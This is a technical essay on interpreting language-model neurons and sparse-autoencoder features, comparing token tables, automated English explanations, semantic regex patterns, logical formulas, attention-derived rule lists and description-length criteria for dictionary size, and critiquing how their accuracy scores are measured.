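The single-token table correctly predicts most of the firings in every layer, but by the last layer four out of five of its predictions that a neuron will fire are wrong. It stores the highest activation seen for each token, whereas OpenAI's table stores the mean, so if a token made the neuron fire even once, the table always predicts that it will do so again. Storing the highest activation raises recall but lowers precision.

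The table of six-token runs is nearly always right when it predicts a firing, but it misses most firings because an exact run of six tokens seldom recurs. More specific questions therefore don't necessarily give higher fidelity. Questions about whole texts would fit the ten training excerpts perfectly but predict nothing about the other ten.

Foote and colleagues' own method keeps only the context tokens that affect a neuron's activation and lets the rest vary. One neuron, for instance, responds to "except" after words such as "everyone". This method had the best F1 score in every layer, but the score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. The researchers suggest that neurons in later layers respond to more abstract concepts, which many tokens can express, so ten excerpts show only part of what each neuron responds to.

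The current token still matters in later layers, even where it poorly predicts the activation of any one neuron. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders with a built-in token table, so the dictionary only has to account for what the current token doesn't explain. In layers 5 to 11 of the smallest GPT-2, the table consistently improved reconstruction of the activations, and the improvement didn't visibly shrink in the deeper layers.

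### When no short explanation may exist

OpenAI cautions that some neurons may have no short description, either because they respond to many unrelated things or because they represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

A token table can easily describe a neuron that responds to unrelated tokens. For example, if a neuron responds to "by", "last" and an opening bracket, the table has three high values, while an English explanation has to join them with "or". A concept that has no word is harder, because the table might predict the neuron well without showing what the tokens have in common.

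But a low score is weak evidence for either possibility, because GPT-4 may have missed a good explanation. OpenAI reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain well. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

Sometimes the short description is of the unit's effect on the model's output. EleutherAI studied a feature that was active on various prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and the explainer model found no pattern in them. The feature made pronouns such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. A person could often answer the short question "Is a gendered pronoun likely here?", but a list of the tokens that activate the feature would hardly suggest that question.

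One can also keep the explanations short and look for features that suit them. Atkinson and Feucht describe how OpenAI researchers started from random directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. They had GPT-4 explain a direction, adjusted the weights to improve the explanation's score, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, while the layer's neurons scored 0.147. So the layer has features that short English explanations fit fairly well. But the procedure selects features that are easy to explain, and the network may rely on others that are not.

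### An audit of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested whether the high scores could be trusted. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, list words and phrases that fit the explanation, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large collection of texts for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the explanation.

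The precision was 0.64, so the neuron was inactive on over a third of the strings that, according to the explanation, should have activated it. The recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that did activate it did not fit the explanation. These results are far better than chance, since explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero. The recall may somewhat understate how well the explanations fit, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only the excerpts with the highest activations.

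The original scores missed these errors because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with high activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of including one. The explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is false. A token table has a separate entry for each year, so with enough data it would get both right.

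The same weakness inflates the scores of explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI points out that a simulator told to look for "stop" can score well on a neuron that responds to the word only after "don't" or "won't".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons influence the model's behaviour as their explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran the model on prompts like this one, but replaced certain neurons' activations with those from a different prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change to 2001.

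They chose the neurons in three ways: at random, by the score of GPT-4's explanation, and by how well a neuron's activation separated the relevant tokens from the others in the prompts. On most tasks, GPT-4's explanations did no better than random choice. They did better for numbers, but still much worse than the token-based method, which amounts to reading a small token table. The token-based method did have the advantage of using tokens from the test prompts themselves.

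Even the token-based method had to change hundreds of neurons at a time to have an effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as expected from the neuron's explanation. The explanations may still correctly describe what activates a neuron, which is all OpenAI had offered. A neuron could respond reliably to years and have little effect alone because many other neurons also respond to them. But anyone who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would usually have done about as well by choosing at random.

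### English or a formal language

Some of the trouble comes from the vagueness of English. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. People can ask a speaker what they meant, but the pipeline that produced these explanations doesn't allow follow-up questions.

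Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of model features, revised OpenAI's prompt in 2025 to tell the explainer to leave out "phrases related to...". This makes the explanations shorter, but "pizza" alone is no clearer than "pizza and related food items" if the neuron also responds to pasta.

Huang and colleagues suggested using a programming language because of this vagueness. A carefully defined part of English might also remove it, but readers would need training because the words would no longer mean quite what they usually do. The researchers argue that if readers need training anyway, it may be better to choose a language whose meaning is already exact.

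Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise in *Semantic Regexes*. A regex is a pattern that a program uses to search text. Their patterns are built from three kinds of parts: an exact string, a word in any of its grammatical forms, and a category such as colours. A pattern can put these parts in sequence, list them as alternatives, or restrict them to a context such as politics. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches a time followed by "p.m."

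GPT-4o-mini wrote patterns to explain SAE features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. On automated tests, these were about as accurate as English explanations. The patterns were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods of writing English explanations. Given different samples of the same GPT-2 feature's activations, GPT-4o-mini wrote the identical pattern 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. Matching descriptions make it much easier to notice when two features do the same thing.

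Boggust and colleagues also tested how much training people need to use the patterns. They gave 24 AI experts a short introduction to the patterns and one example. The participants then wrote phrases that should activate a feature and one similar phrase that should not. They did at least as well with patterns as with English on 9 of 12 features. Everyone who saw the "p.m." pattern included "p.m." in their phrases, while one person who read the English version took it to mean any time in the evening.

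So readers may need less training than Huang and colleagues feared, at least if they are experts and the language is designed to be readable. A general programming language could require much more. The patterns are also only partly formal, because the notation makes clear how the parts combine, but the meaning of a category still depends on English. For example, the category "musician" described a feature that responds to the names of famous musicians, and a reader could reasonably expect the feature to respond to "guitarist" as well.

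The patterns were longer and used more categories in later layers, which fits the token table's decline in Foote and colleagues' experiment. For features that respond to many unrelated things, the patterns sometimes became long lists of exact strings joined with "or", which are close to token tables with most of the entries missing.

### What newer explainers compete against

Much of the improvement since 2023 has come from explaining SAE features instead of neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the features are much more interpretable. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Another Claude model explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations from the explanations. On average, its predictions were significantly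 more accurate for the features.

Researchers have also improved the choice of examples used to generate explanations. In OpenAI's experiment, explanations scored best when GPT-4 saw only the excerpts with the highest activations. EleutherAI found that, for SAE features, examples from the whole range of activations worked better, because the top examples led to explanations that were too narrow. The results are compatible because EleutherAI also tested its explanations on weaker activations. But when EleutherAI had a model write sentences to fit each explanation, the sentences for a significant fraction of the explanations didn't activate the feature.

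Newer explainers can run their own experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that proposes several explanations, ranks and refines them, and runs Python code to check them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a model to produce an explanation from a feature's direction, without example texts. The explanations are still short. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a typical one has 10 to 20 tokens, and a model checks it by simulation, much as in 2023.

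It is hard to say how much of the gap these methods have closed, because their features and scores differ from OpenAI's. They are also compared with different baselines, none of which is a token table. *SAGE* (2025), which uses GPT-5 to write explanations, compares them with those from Neuronpedia's method. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares its explanations with those from Neuronpedia and Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Boggust and colleagues compare their patterns with two kinds of English explanation.

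An explainer can score higher than another even if it has only found which tokens activate a feature. This is especially likely in early layers, where many features hardly depend on context. Researchers could detect such cases by comparing the explanations with a token table, which takes little extra work to build because it only requires averaging activations they have to record anyway.

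## Logical formulas and rule lists: how accuracy grows with length

A token table for a GPT-2 neuron has about 50,000 entries, while an English explanation may have only five words. Descriptions made of two to a few hundred simple conditions, joined by "and", "or" and "not", fall between the two in length. Researchers can lengthen such a description one condition at a time and measure how much accuracy each addition brings.

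### Formulas made of labelled concepts

The first attempts concerned images. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, explained a neuron by finding the one concept, such as "water" or "bed", that best matched the parts of images where the neuron was most active. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the single concept with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

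They studied 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. Their test images had individual pixels labelled with concepts from a list of 1,105. They counted a neuron as "on" at a pixel if its activation there was among its top 0.5%.

There are billions of possible formulas with just three concepts, so Mu and Andreas used a shortcut called beam search. The program scores every concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with "and", "or" or "and not" plus another concept, scores the results, keeps the ten best again, and continues up to a length limit. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

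IoU = (pixels where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of the two holds).

If the neuron is on at 100 pixels, the formula is true at 100 pixels, and 50 pixels are in both sets, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, a 68% increase. Formulas with more than ten concepts added little more. Both averages are low, equivalent to about 0.11 and 0.18 in F1, the measure used for the token tables.

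Some of the growth in accuracy is automatic, because the best formula of up to ten concepts can't score lower than the best single concept, which is one of the candidates. Mu and Andreas also scored the formulas on the same images they used to find them, so the scores don't measure how well the formulas fit new images.

It is also easy to improve a low score. Suppose the current score is I/U, and we use "or" to add a concept that newly covers a pixels where the neuron is on and b pixels where it is off. The score becomes

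(I + a) / (U + b),

because U already includes every pixel where the neuron is on. The new score is higher whenever a/b is greater than I/U. At a score of 0.08, adding "cow" helps if the neuron is on at 8 new cow pixels for every 100 where it is off. That is far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, so the association is real. But few people would say that a neuron detects cows if it is off at more than 90% of cow pixels.

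La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially, and they recommend using several measures together. In their experiment, the average IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.08 with three. But among images where a neuron was active, the share in which its activity overlapped the described concepts stayed at 14%, so by this measure the two extra concepts explained no more of the neuron's behaviour.

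A better search for formulas doesn't raise the scores much. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* describes an algorithm that always finds the best formula within a length limit, under a few assumptions about how formulas are built. For formulas of up to three concepts, beam search missed the best one for 9%, 23% and 39% of the neurons in three networks. But for the neurons in the first network where the two methods disagreed, the better formulas raised the average score only from 0.073 to 0.077. So the low scores must come mostly from the formulas being short or from the available concepts.

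Unlimited length wouldn't guarantee a perfect score either. If two pixels have the same labels, every formula gives them the same answer, even if the neuron is on at one and off at the other. The proof that yes/no questions can capture every feature relies on questions that each identify one exact input, and a list of 1,105 concepts doesn't provide a question like that for every input.

### One idea or several

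Some of Mu and Andreas's formulas read as a single idea, while others join concepts that seem unrelated. The table shows two of each kind, with scores at maximum lengths of one, three and ten concepts.

| Neuron | Some of the concepts joined by "or" | One | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard, orchard, corn field | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 106 | bullring, volleyball court, baseball field, tennis court | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
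| 18 | badlands, needleleaf forest, slot machine, junkyard, cow | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| 16 | indoor ice rink, martial arts gym, windmill, fire escape | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |

Neuron 7 seems to respond to crop fields and neuron 106 to sports grounds. The best single concept for neuron 106, "bullring", was misleading, and the longer formula made the general idea clear. Neurons 18 and 16 have no apparent general idea of this kind. The scores don't reflect this difference, since neuron 16's score more than tripled as its formula got longer and ended up close to neuron 7's.

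Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts and that the other 88 had learned something meaningful. For 28 of those 88, the words in the formula looked unrelated, but the images that activated the neuron had something in common. For example, the images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all showed vertical rails. The list of concepts has no label for vertical rails, so the search approximated it with three objects that have them. A formula that seems to join unrelated concepts may therefore only show that the question language lacks the right word.

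Mu and Andreas found no common property of this kind for neuron 18, and it is debatable whether its formula is still an interpretation. A person can understand every part of the formula and apply it to a new image, which is much more than anyone can do with a list of a million texts. Formulas with odd combinations can also be useful for prediction. One neuron that contributes to the scene label "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit didn't have this effect on other networks, which suggests that the formula described a quirk of this one.

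A formula with unrelated parts can be a good interpretation if each part is true on its own. But the single score of 0.081 for neuron 18's whole formula doesn't show which parts are true. Some may have been added only because the threshold for adding a concept was so low. Until someone checks the parts separately, as Mu and Andreas did with the igloo, the formula is better regarded as a list of hypotheses.

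Longer formulas may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. The share of explanations unique to one neuron rose from 42% with one concept to 97% with three and 100% with ten. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of significant specialisation. However, there are billions of possible three-concept formulas and only 512 neurons, so even small differences between two similar neurons could easily lead to different formulas.

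### The same search on sentences

Mu and Andreas also applied their method to a network that receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here most of the basic conditions were about words, such as whether "sitting" appears in the hypothesis, and others were about parts of speech or the share of words the two sentences have in common.

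The scores were still rising when formulas passed 30 conditions. This may be because a formula for a neuron that responds to a topic needs a separate condition for each word associated with that topic. Mu and Andreas tried to reduce this problem with an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with the five words closest to it in meaning, joined by "or". "NEIGHBORS(couch)" counts as one condition although it contains five, so the length of a formula again depends on the question language.

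Some short formulas were quite informative. One neuron responded mainly to "nobody" in the hypothesis, and its formula scored 0.465. For the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The premise neither entails nor contradicts the new hypothesis, because someone else might also be cooking, but the network predicted a contradiction.

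Another formula scored higher, at 0.586, but Mu and Andreas describe the neuron's role as unclear. The formula is true if the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is the case for nearly every pair of ordinary sentences. If a neuron is active on 60% of pairs, a formula that is true of every pair scores 0.6 without explaining anything, so a score means little unless we also know how often the neuron is active.

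La Rosa and colleagues found the same effect in images. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and looked for a three-concept formula for each. The weakest range had the highest average score, 0.27, against 0.09 for the strongest. But its formulas were often combinations like "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to much of almost any picture.

Even a formula that fits a neuron well may explain little about how the network succeeds at its task. In the sentence network, the better a short formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (correlation −0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that simple rules about words are poor evidence of whether one sentence implies another, so the neurons these rules describe best are the ones that rely on shortcuts.

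### Rules from the weights of an attention head

A search over labelled concepts looks for a formula whose outputs are similar to the neuron's, without examining how the neuron computes them. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead derive rules from the calculation that produces a feature. They studied GPT-2 small and concentrated on its attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

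An attention head gives each position up to the current one a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on each head's output. The activation of one of the resulting features is

σ(Σ aᵢvᵢ),

where the sum runs over the positions, aᵢ is the share of attention that position i receives, and vᵢ measures how strongly the content of that position pushes the feature up or down. The function σ typically replaces a negative total with zero.

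The researchers also used another SAE to break the head's input into features. The weights then determine two kinds of score. The attention score of a pair of input features measures how much attention a token with the first feature pays to a token with the second. The value score measures how much the second feature raises or lowers the output feature when its token receives attention. These scores give three types of rule.

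A skip-gram rule applies when one thing appears before another, with anything in between. For example, a first-layer feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier, which Friedman and colleagues write as "[If] ... [then]". This is a question about a two-token subsequence ending at the current token. Another of their examples is "[Canadian city] ... speaks", which makes "English" more likely next.

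In an absence rule, the earlier item suppresses the output. For example, "Montreal ... speaks" makes "English" less likely, even though Montreal is a Canadian city. A complete description of the feature would therefore require "Montreal" to be absent.

A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on whether one pattern occurs more often than another. For example, one first-layer feature tends to activate more strongly when "games" has appeared several times. The researchers isolated only a few such examples.

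### Ranking the rules and joining them

The input SAE has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues selected the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores. For each of these, they selected the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores, which left 10,000 pairs.

They then ranked the pairs in two ways. The simpler method multiplies the two scores, so a pair ranks highly if the earlier token both attracts attention and raises the output feature. The other method multiplies each pair's attention score by a factor set to 1 and calculates how much the feature's activation would change if that factor changed slightly. This second method requires a small set of training texts, while the first needs only the weights. Finally, they joined the highest-ranked rules with "or" and predicted that the feature would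 be active whenever at least one rule applied.

In the reported results, around 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of features well. Features in higher layers generally needed more rules and still scored lower. The dial method found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also produced more false alarms.

Some of these lists are easier to understand than their length suggests. One feature activates when words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat" come after "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck". Each combination is a separate rule, but a person can quickly see that they are all about driving. In the pattern language of Boggust and colleagues, a single category might replace all the vehicle words.

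In higher layers, the number of rules understates the length of the full description. The first layer's inputs correspond to tokens, but later rules refer to SAE features that need descriptions of their own. If every feature took 100 rules and each rule mentioned two features from the layer below, a second-layer feature could require 20,000 rules about tokens (100 × 2 × 100), and a third-layer feature four million. This calculation ignores overlaps between lists, but it also ignores the feed-forward layers in between, which Friedman and colleagues leave out of their rules.

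### How common absence rules are

Friedman and colleagues give three different figures for absence rules. In the abstract, they report them in over a fourth of features as early as the first layer. In the introduction, they give the share as over a third, apparently also for the first layer. In the experiments, they report a suppressing feature for "the majority" of skip-gram features.

The appendix only plots the percentages by layer and gives no overall figure, so it doesn't settle the matter. It also reports that absence rules become more common in higher layers, so the first two figures could describe the first layer and the third all layers together. But the appendix uses a slightly different definition as well. The main text starts from the input feature with the highest value score and then finds its best partner, while the appendix takes the pair with the highest product of the two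 scores. These methods can select different pairs and so give different counts. The safest conclusion is that absence rules are common and become more common in higher layers.

All three figures count features whose weights contain a possible absence rule. In actual text, only 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing feature.

### A test without near misses

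The finding about 100 rules depends on an easy test. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues used the 100 texts with the highest activations as positive examples and 100 random texts with zero activation as negative ones. (The appendix says 150 of each, but either split leaves 50 of each for testing.) The test therefore has no texts that activate the feature weakly or moderately, and hardly any that resemble the positive examples without activating it.

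Tests with random negative examples favour long lists of rules. Adding a rule with "or" can turn a no into a yes but never the reverse, so recall can't fall. It should also cause more false alarms and so lower precision, but these tests miss many false alarms, as OpenAI's did. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision.

Equal numbers of positive and negative examples also make the scores higher than they would be on ordinary text. Suppose a list marks 90% of the active cases as active, along with 5% of the inactive ones. In a balanced test, its precision is about 95%. If the feature is active on only 1% of tokens in ordinary text, the precision there is about 15%, because inactive tokens are so numerous that they account for most of those marked active. A description that marks every example as active would get an F1 score of 0.67 in the balanced test,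 so a score of 0.67 doesn't show that a description is accurate.

The missing middle range of activations could also contain different behaviour. La Rosa and colleagues examined the full range in an image network and found a neuron that responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. They judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found by looking only at the strongest activations. These are subjective judgements about image networks, and GPT-2's attention features might behave differently. Still, a rule list that works for a feature's 100 strongest examples could miss much of what the feature does on other examples.

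### What a long list can reveal

Friedman and colleagues have a good reply. Their rules reveal behaviour that people would probably miss by reading examples. One feature in the first layer is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not at the end of Twitter's address, because "twitter" suppresses it. Most people who read the strongest examples would describe the feature as "the end of a web address", since even a large collection of active examples doesn't directly show which word is missing from all of them.

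"twitter" suppresses this feature even though its value score is almost zero, at −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". It does so by drawing attention away from "://", since its attention score is higher, at 0.097 against 0.079. Suppose "://" normally receives half of the attention and contributes 0.5 × 0.119, or about 0.060. If "twitter" takes half of that share, the total falls to 0.25 × 0.119 − 0.25 × 0.007, or 0.028. Nearly all of the drop comes from the attention that "://" loses rather than from the negative score of "twitter".

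Friedman and colleagues tested this kind of rule, in the first layer only, by adding suppressing words to the beginning of texts that matched a skip-gram rule. The average activation fell, and it fell further as they added more copies of those words. This is better evidence than a match on existing texts, because the rules predicted the effect of changing the texts.

The simpler ranking method also has the advantage of selecting rules from the weights, without using any texts. The resulting list therefore can't fit examples by storing their answers, as a lookup table does. If it predicts the feature's activity, it has probably captured part of the mechanism.

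However, the test of the 100 rules used only skip-grams, so it doesn't show how much absence rules would improve the predictions. It might not have detected an improvement anyway, because so few of the negative examples were near misses.

Neuron to Graph, an earlier method by Foote and colleagues, illustrates what example-based rules can miss. It takes excerpts on which a neuron is highly active and trims the start of each as long as the activation stays above half its original value. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to find which matter. A small language model suggests substitutes for the tokens that matter, and the method keeps any substitute that leaves the activation above half. It then combines the results into a branching graph of tokens.

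These graphs had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.84 in the first layer, and 0.38 and 0.68 in the sixth and last. The method discards every substitution that switches the neuron off, so the graphs contain no absence rules. They can show which earlier words must be present for a neuron to fire, but not which words would stop it from firing.

The graphs did help the researchers find a neuron that responds to a wide range of apparently unrelated tokens. Each of these tokens belongs to a sequence that has already occurred in the text, as in "ab ... ab". A list of the tokens is long and seems arbitrary. The question "Does this repeat an earlier sequence?" is short, but it requires comparing two parts of the text, which a graph of particular tokens cannot express. So a long list sometimes indicates that the question language lacks a useful condition, much as the image labels lacked "vertical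 rails".

### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

Rule lists can also describe a model's final output. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a small language model's predictions with those of rules based on simple statistics from its training data, a set of children's stories. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then predicts the next token from what followed that pattern in the training stories. For a passage ending in "Roxy loved to", the best rule matched a full stop, then any token, then "loved to". Both the rule and the model predicted "play".

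For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose next-token probabilities were closest to the model's. The table shows how often the rule's most likely token matched the model's in stories outside the model's training data. The last row is for one fixed procedure, which always uses the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training data.

| Tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
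|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 | 5 | 13 | 34 | 89 | 233 | 378 |
| Agreement, best rule (%) | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Agreement, fixed procedure (%) | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

Each extra token of context raises agreement, but by less than the one before. Agreement reaches 79% with a different measure of closeness, and 68% in a similar experiment with a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

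By seven tokens, the best rule is 21 percentage points ahead of the fixed procedure. But the best rule is chosen from 378 candidates after seeing the model's answer, while the fixed procedure makes its prediction in advance. Having more candidates makes a close match more likely, whether or not the model uses anything like the chosen rule. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because they can't be used to predict which rule will fit a new text. As with the question about unit 4,312, one has to run the model first to find out.

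## A dictionary that grows until every text has its own entry

Lengthening a rule list doesn't change the feature it describes, but researchers can change a sparse autoencoder's features by choosing how many entries its dictionary has. Larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower features, which are easier to describe exactly. But a dictionary with one entry for every text would explain nothing, even though its descriptions would be perfect.

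### How features split

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues called this effect feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained dictionaries of several sizes on the activations of a small language model. The smallest had 512 entries, one of which was active on base64, a format for writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three for base64, and a dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

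Of the three features, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that the strings it responded to encoded ordinary text. So splitting can reveal a distinction nobody was looking for. But in one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

Training encourages splitting because it rewards dictionaries that need few active entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. With six entries, one for each colour and each shape, a blue square activates two. With nine entries, one for each combination, it activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information. If there were ten properties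 with ten possible values each, a hundred entries would be enough, but having only one active at a time would require ten billion.

Broad and narrow concepts cause a similar problem. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), training reliably keeps two features apart if switching one off leaves the other free to take all its usual values. "Animal" and "bird" fail this condition, because anything that isn't an animal isn't a bird either.

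A better training score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries scores better than the best possible dictionary with two.

Once each text has its own entry, only one entry is active at a time and the reconstruction is perfect. Each entry also has a perfectly accurate question, the one the proof of phrasability uses for that text. The dictionary is then a lookup table and doesn't show what any two texts have in common.

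### The shortest total description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a way to decide when a dictionary is too large. They use the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state. Suppose we want to send a network's activations to a friend. We first send the dictionary, and then, for each token of text, we send a list of the active entries and how strongly each is active. The friend can use the dictionary to turn the lists back into approximate activations. The total length is

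length of the dictionary + length of all the lists.

The principle selects the dictionary with the smallest total among those whose reconstruction error is below a chosen limit. Researchers can calculate this total, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because they compare only dictionaries they have trained.

For the list that describes one token, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper bound:

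DL ≤ L0(B + log₂ D).

Here DL is the description length in bits, L0 is the number of active entries, and D is the number of entries in the dictionary. Each active entry takes log₂ D bits to identify and B bits to record how strongly it is active.

Their main example is an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2. It has about 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active on a typical token. With B = 7, each active entry takes 7 + 14.6 = 21.6 bits, so the list takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376. (Raw activations can be negative, so they really need an eighth bit for the sign, which brings the total to 6,144.)

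At the other extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. One entry is active, and D is 50,257^128, so the bound is

7 + 128 × log₂(50,257) ≈ 2,006 bits.

*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits because it multiplies by 7 where the formula adds 7. When a reader asked about this figure in a comment on the web version, the reply confirmed the multiplication and pointed out that the SAE needs fewer bits even without it. That is correct, but adding 7 instead shrinks the SAE's lead over the table of texts from about 12,600 bits to 600 and moves the raw activations from second place to last. The SAE also has the advantage of being allowed some error, since it accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods are exact.

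### What the dictionary costs

The bound doesn't count the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume that these are negligible because we send the dictionary only once, however many tokens we describe. This is reasonable for Bloom's SAE. At 7 bits per number, its dictionary takes about 134 million bits (25,000 × 768 × 7). The SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, according to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, and over that many tokens the dictionary adds less than half a bit per token.

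The table of all possible texts would have about 10^602 rows, each containing 768 numbers. This size, far more than the difference between 1,405 and 2,006 bits, rules the table out.

A smaller lookup table shows how misleading the bound can be on its own. Suppose the dictionary memorises the training data, with one row for each of its 300 million tokens instead of one for every possible text. Specifying a row then takes only 28 bits, and the bound is 35 bits per token, about a fortieth of the number for the SAE. But each row takes 5,376 bits and describes only one token, so with the dictionary included, this takes slightly more bits than sending the raw activations.

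| Description | Bits per token for the list | Bits per token for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAE | 1,405 | less than 0.5 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 |
| One entry per training token | 35 | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible text | 2,006 | about 10^597 |

### Pen strokes

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs on the images with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries, and compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error on test images. They calculated the length of the lists from how often each entry took each value.

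With very large dictionaries and few active entries, the entries looked like whole digits from the collection. With small dictionaries and many active entries, they looked like dots or small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. The description was shortest between these extremes, where the entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

This result is encouraging because a person might also describe a digit by its strokes. But the researchers judged the entries by looking at a sample, and they again left out the bits needed to store the dictionary. If each entry has 784 numbers, one per pixel, and each number takes about 5 bits, every thousand entries would add roughly 65 bits for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Handwriting is also an easy case because people write digits in strokes. It isn't clear that a language model's activations have equally familiar parts.

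### When a split pays for itself

The principle also gives a rule for when a dictionary should split features. Suppose two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have one entry for A and one for B, both of which are active when both features are present. Or it can have three entries, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The average number of bits an entry takes per text is the entropy of whether it is active, which is 0.469 for an entry active in 10% of texts. If A and B each occur in 10% of texts, the results depend on how often they occur together:

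| Texts with both A and B | Active entries: two-entry dictionary | Active entries: three-entry dictionary | Bits: two-entry dictionary | Bits: three-entry dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as expected by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, so a sparsity penalty favours it in both cases. Description length favours it only if A and B occur together often enough, here in more than about 2.5% of texts. This often agrees with common sense, in that "New York" would get its own entry but "New" and "Thursday" in the same text would not.

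However, the rule depends only on how often features occur, not on what they do. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts as an example of undesirable splitting. Bricken and colleagues interpreted the same features differently. They thought the single P feature in a small dictionary was the one that needed explaining, because the model could have achieved the same effect without using those neurons. The narrower P features had different effects on the model's predictions, which is a good reason to keep them separate even if doing so saves no bits.

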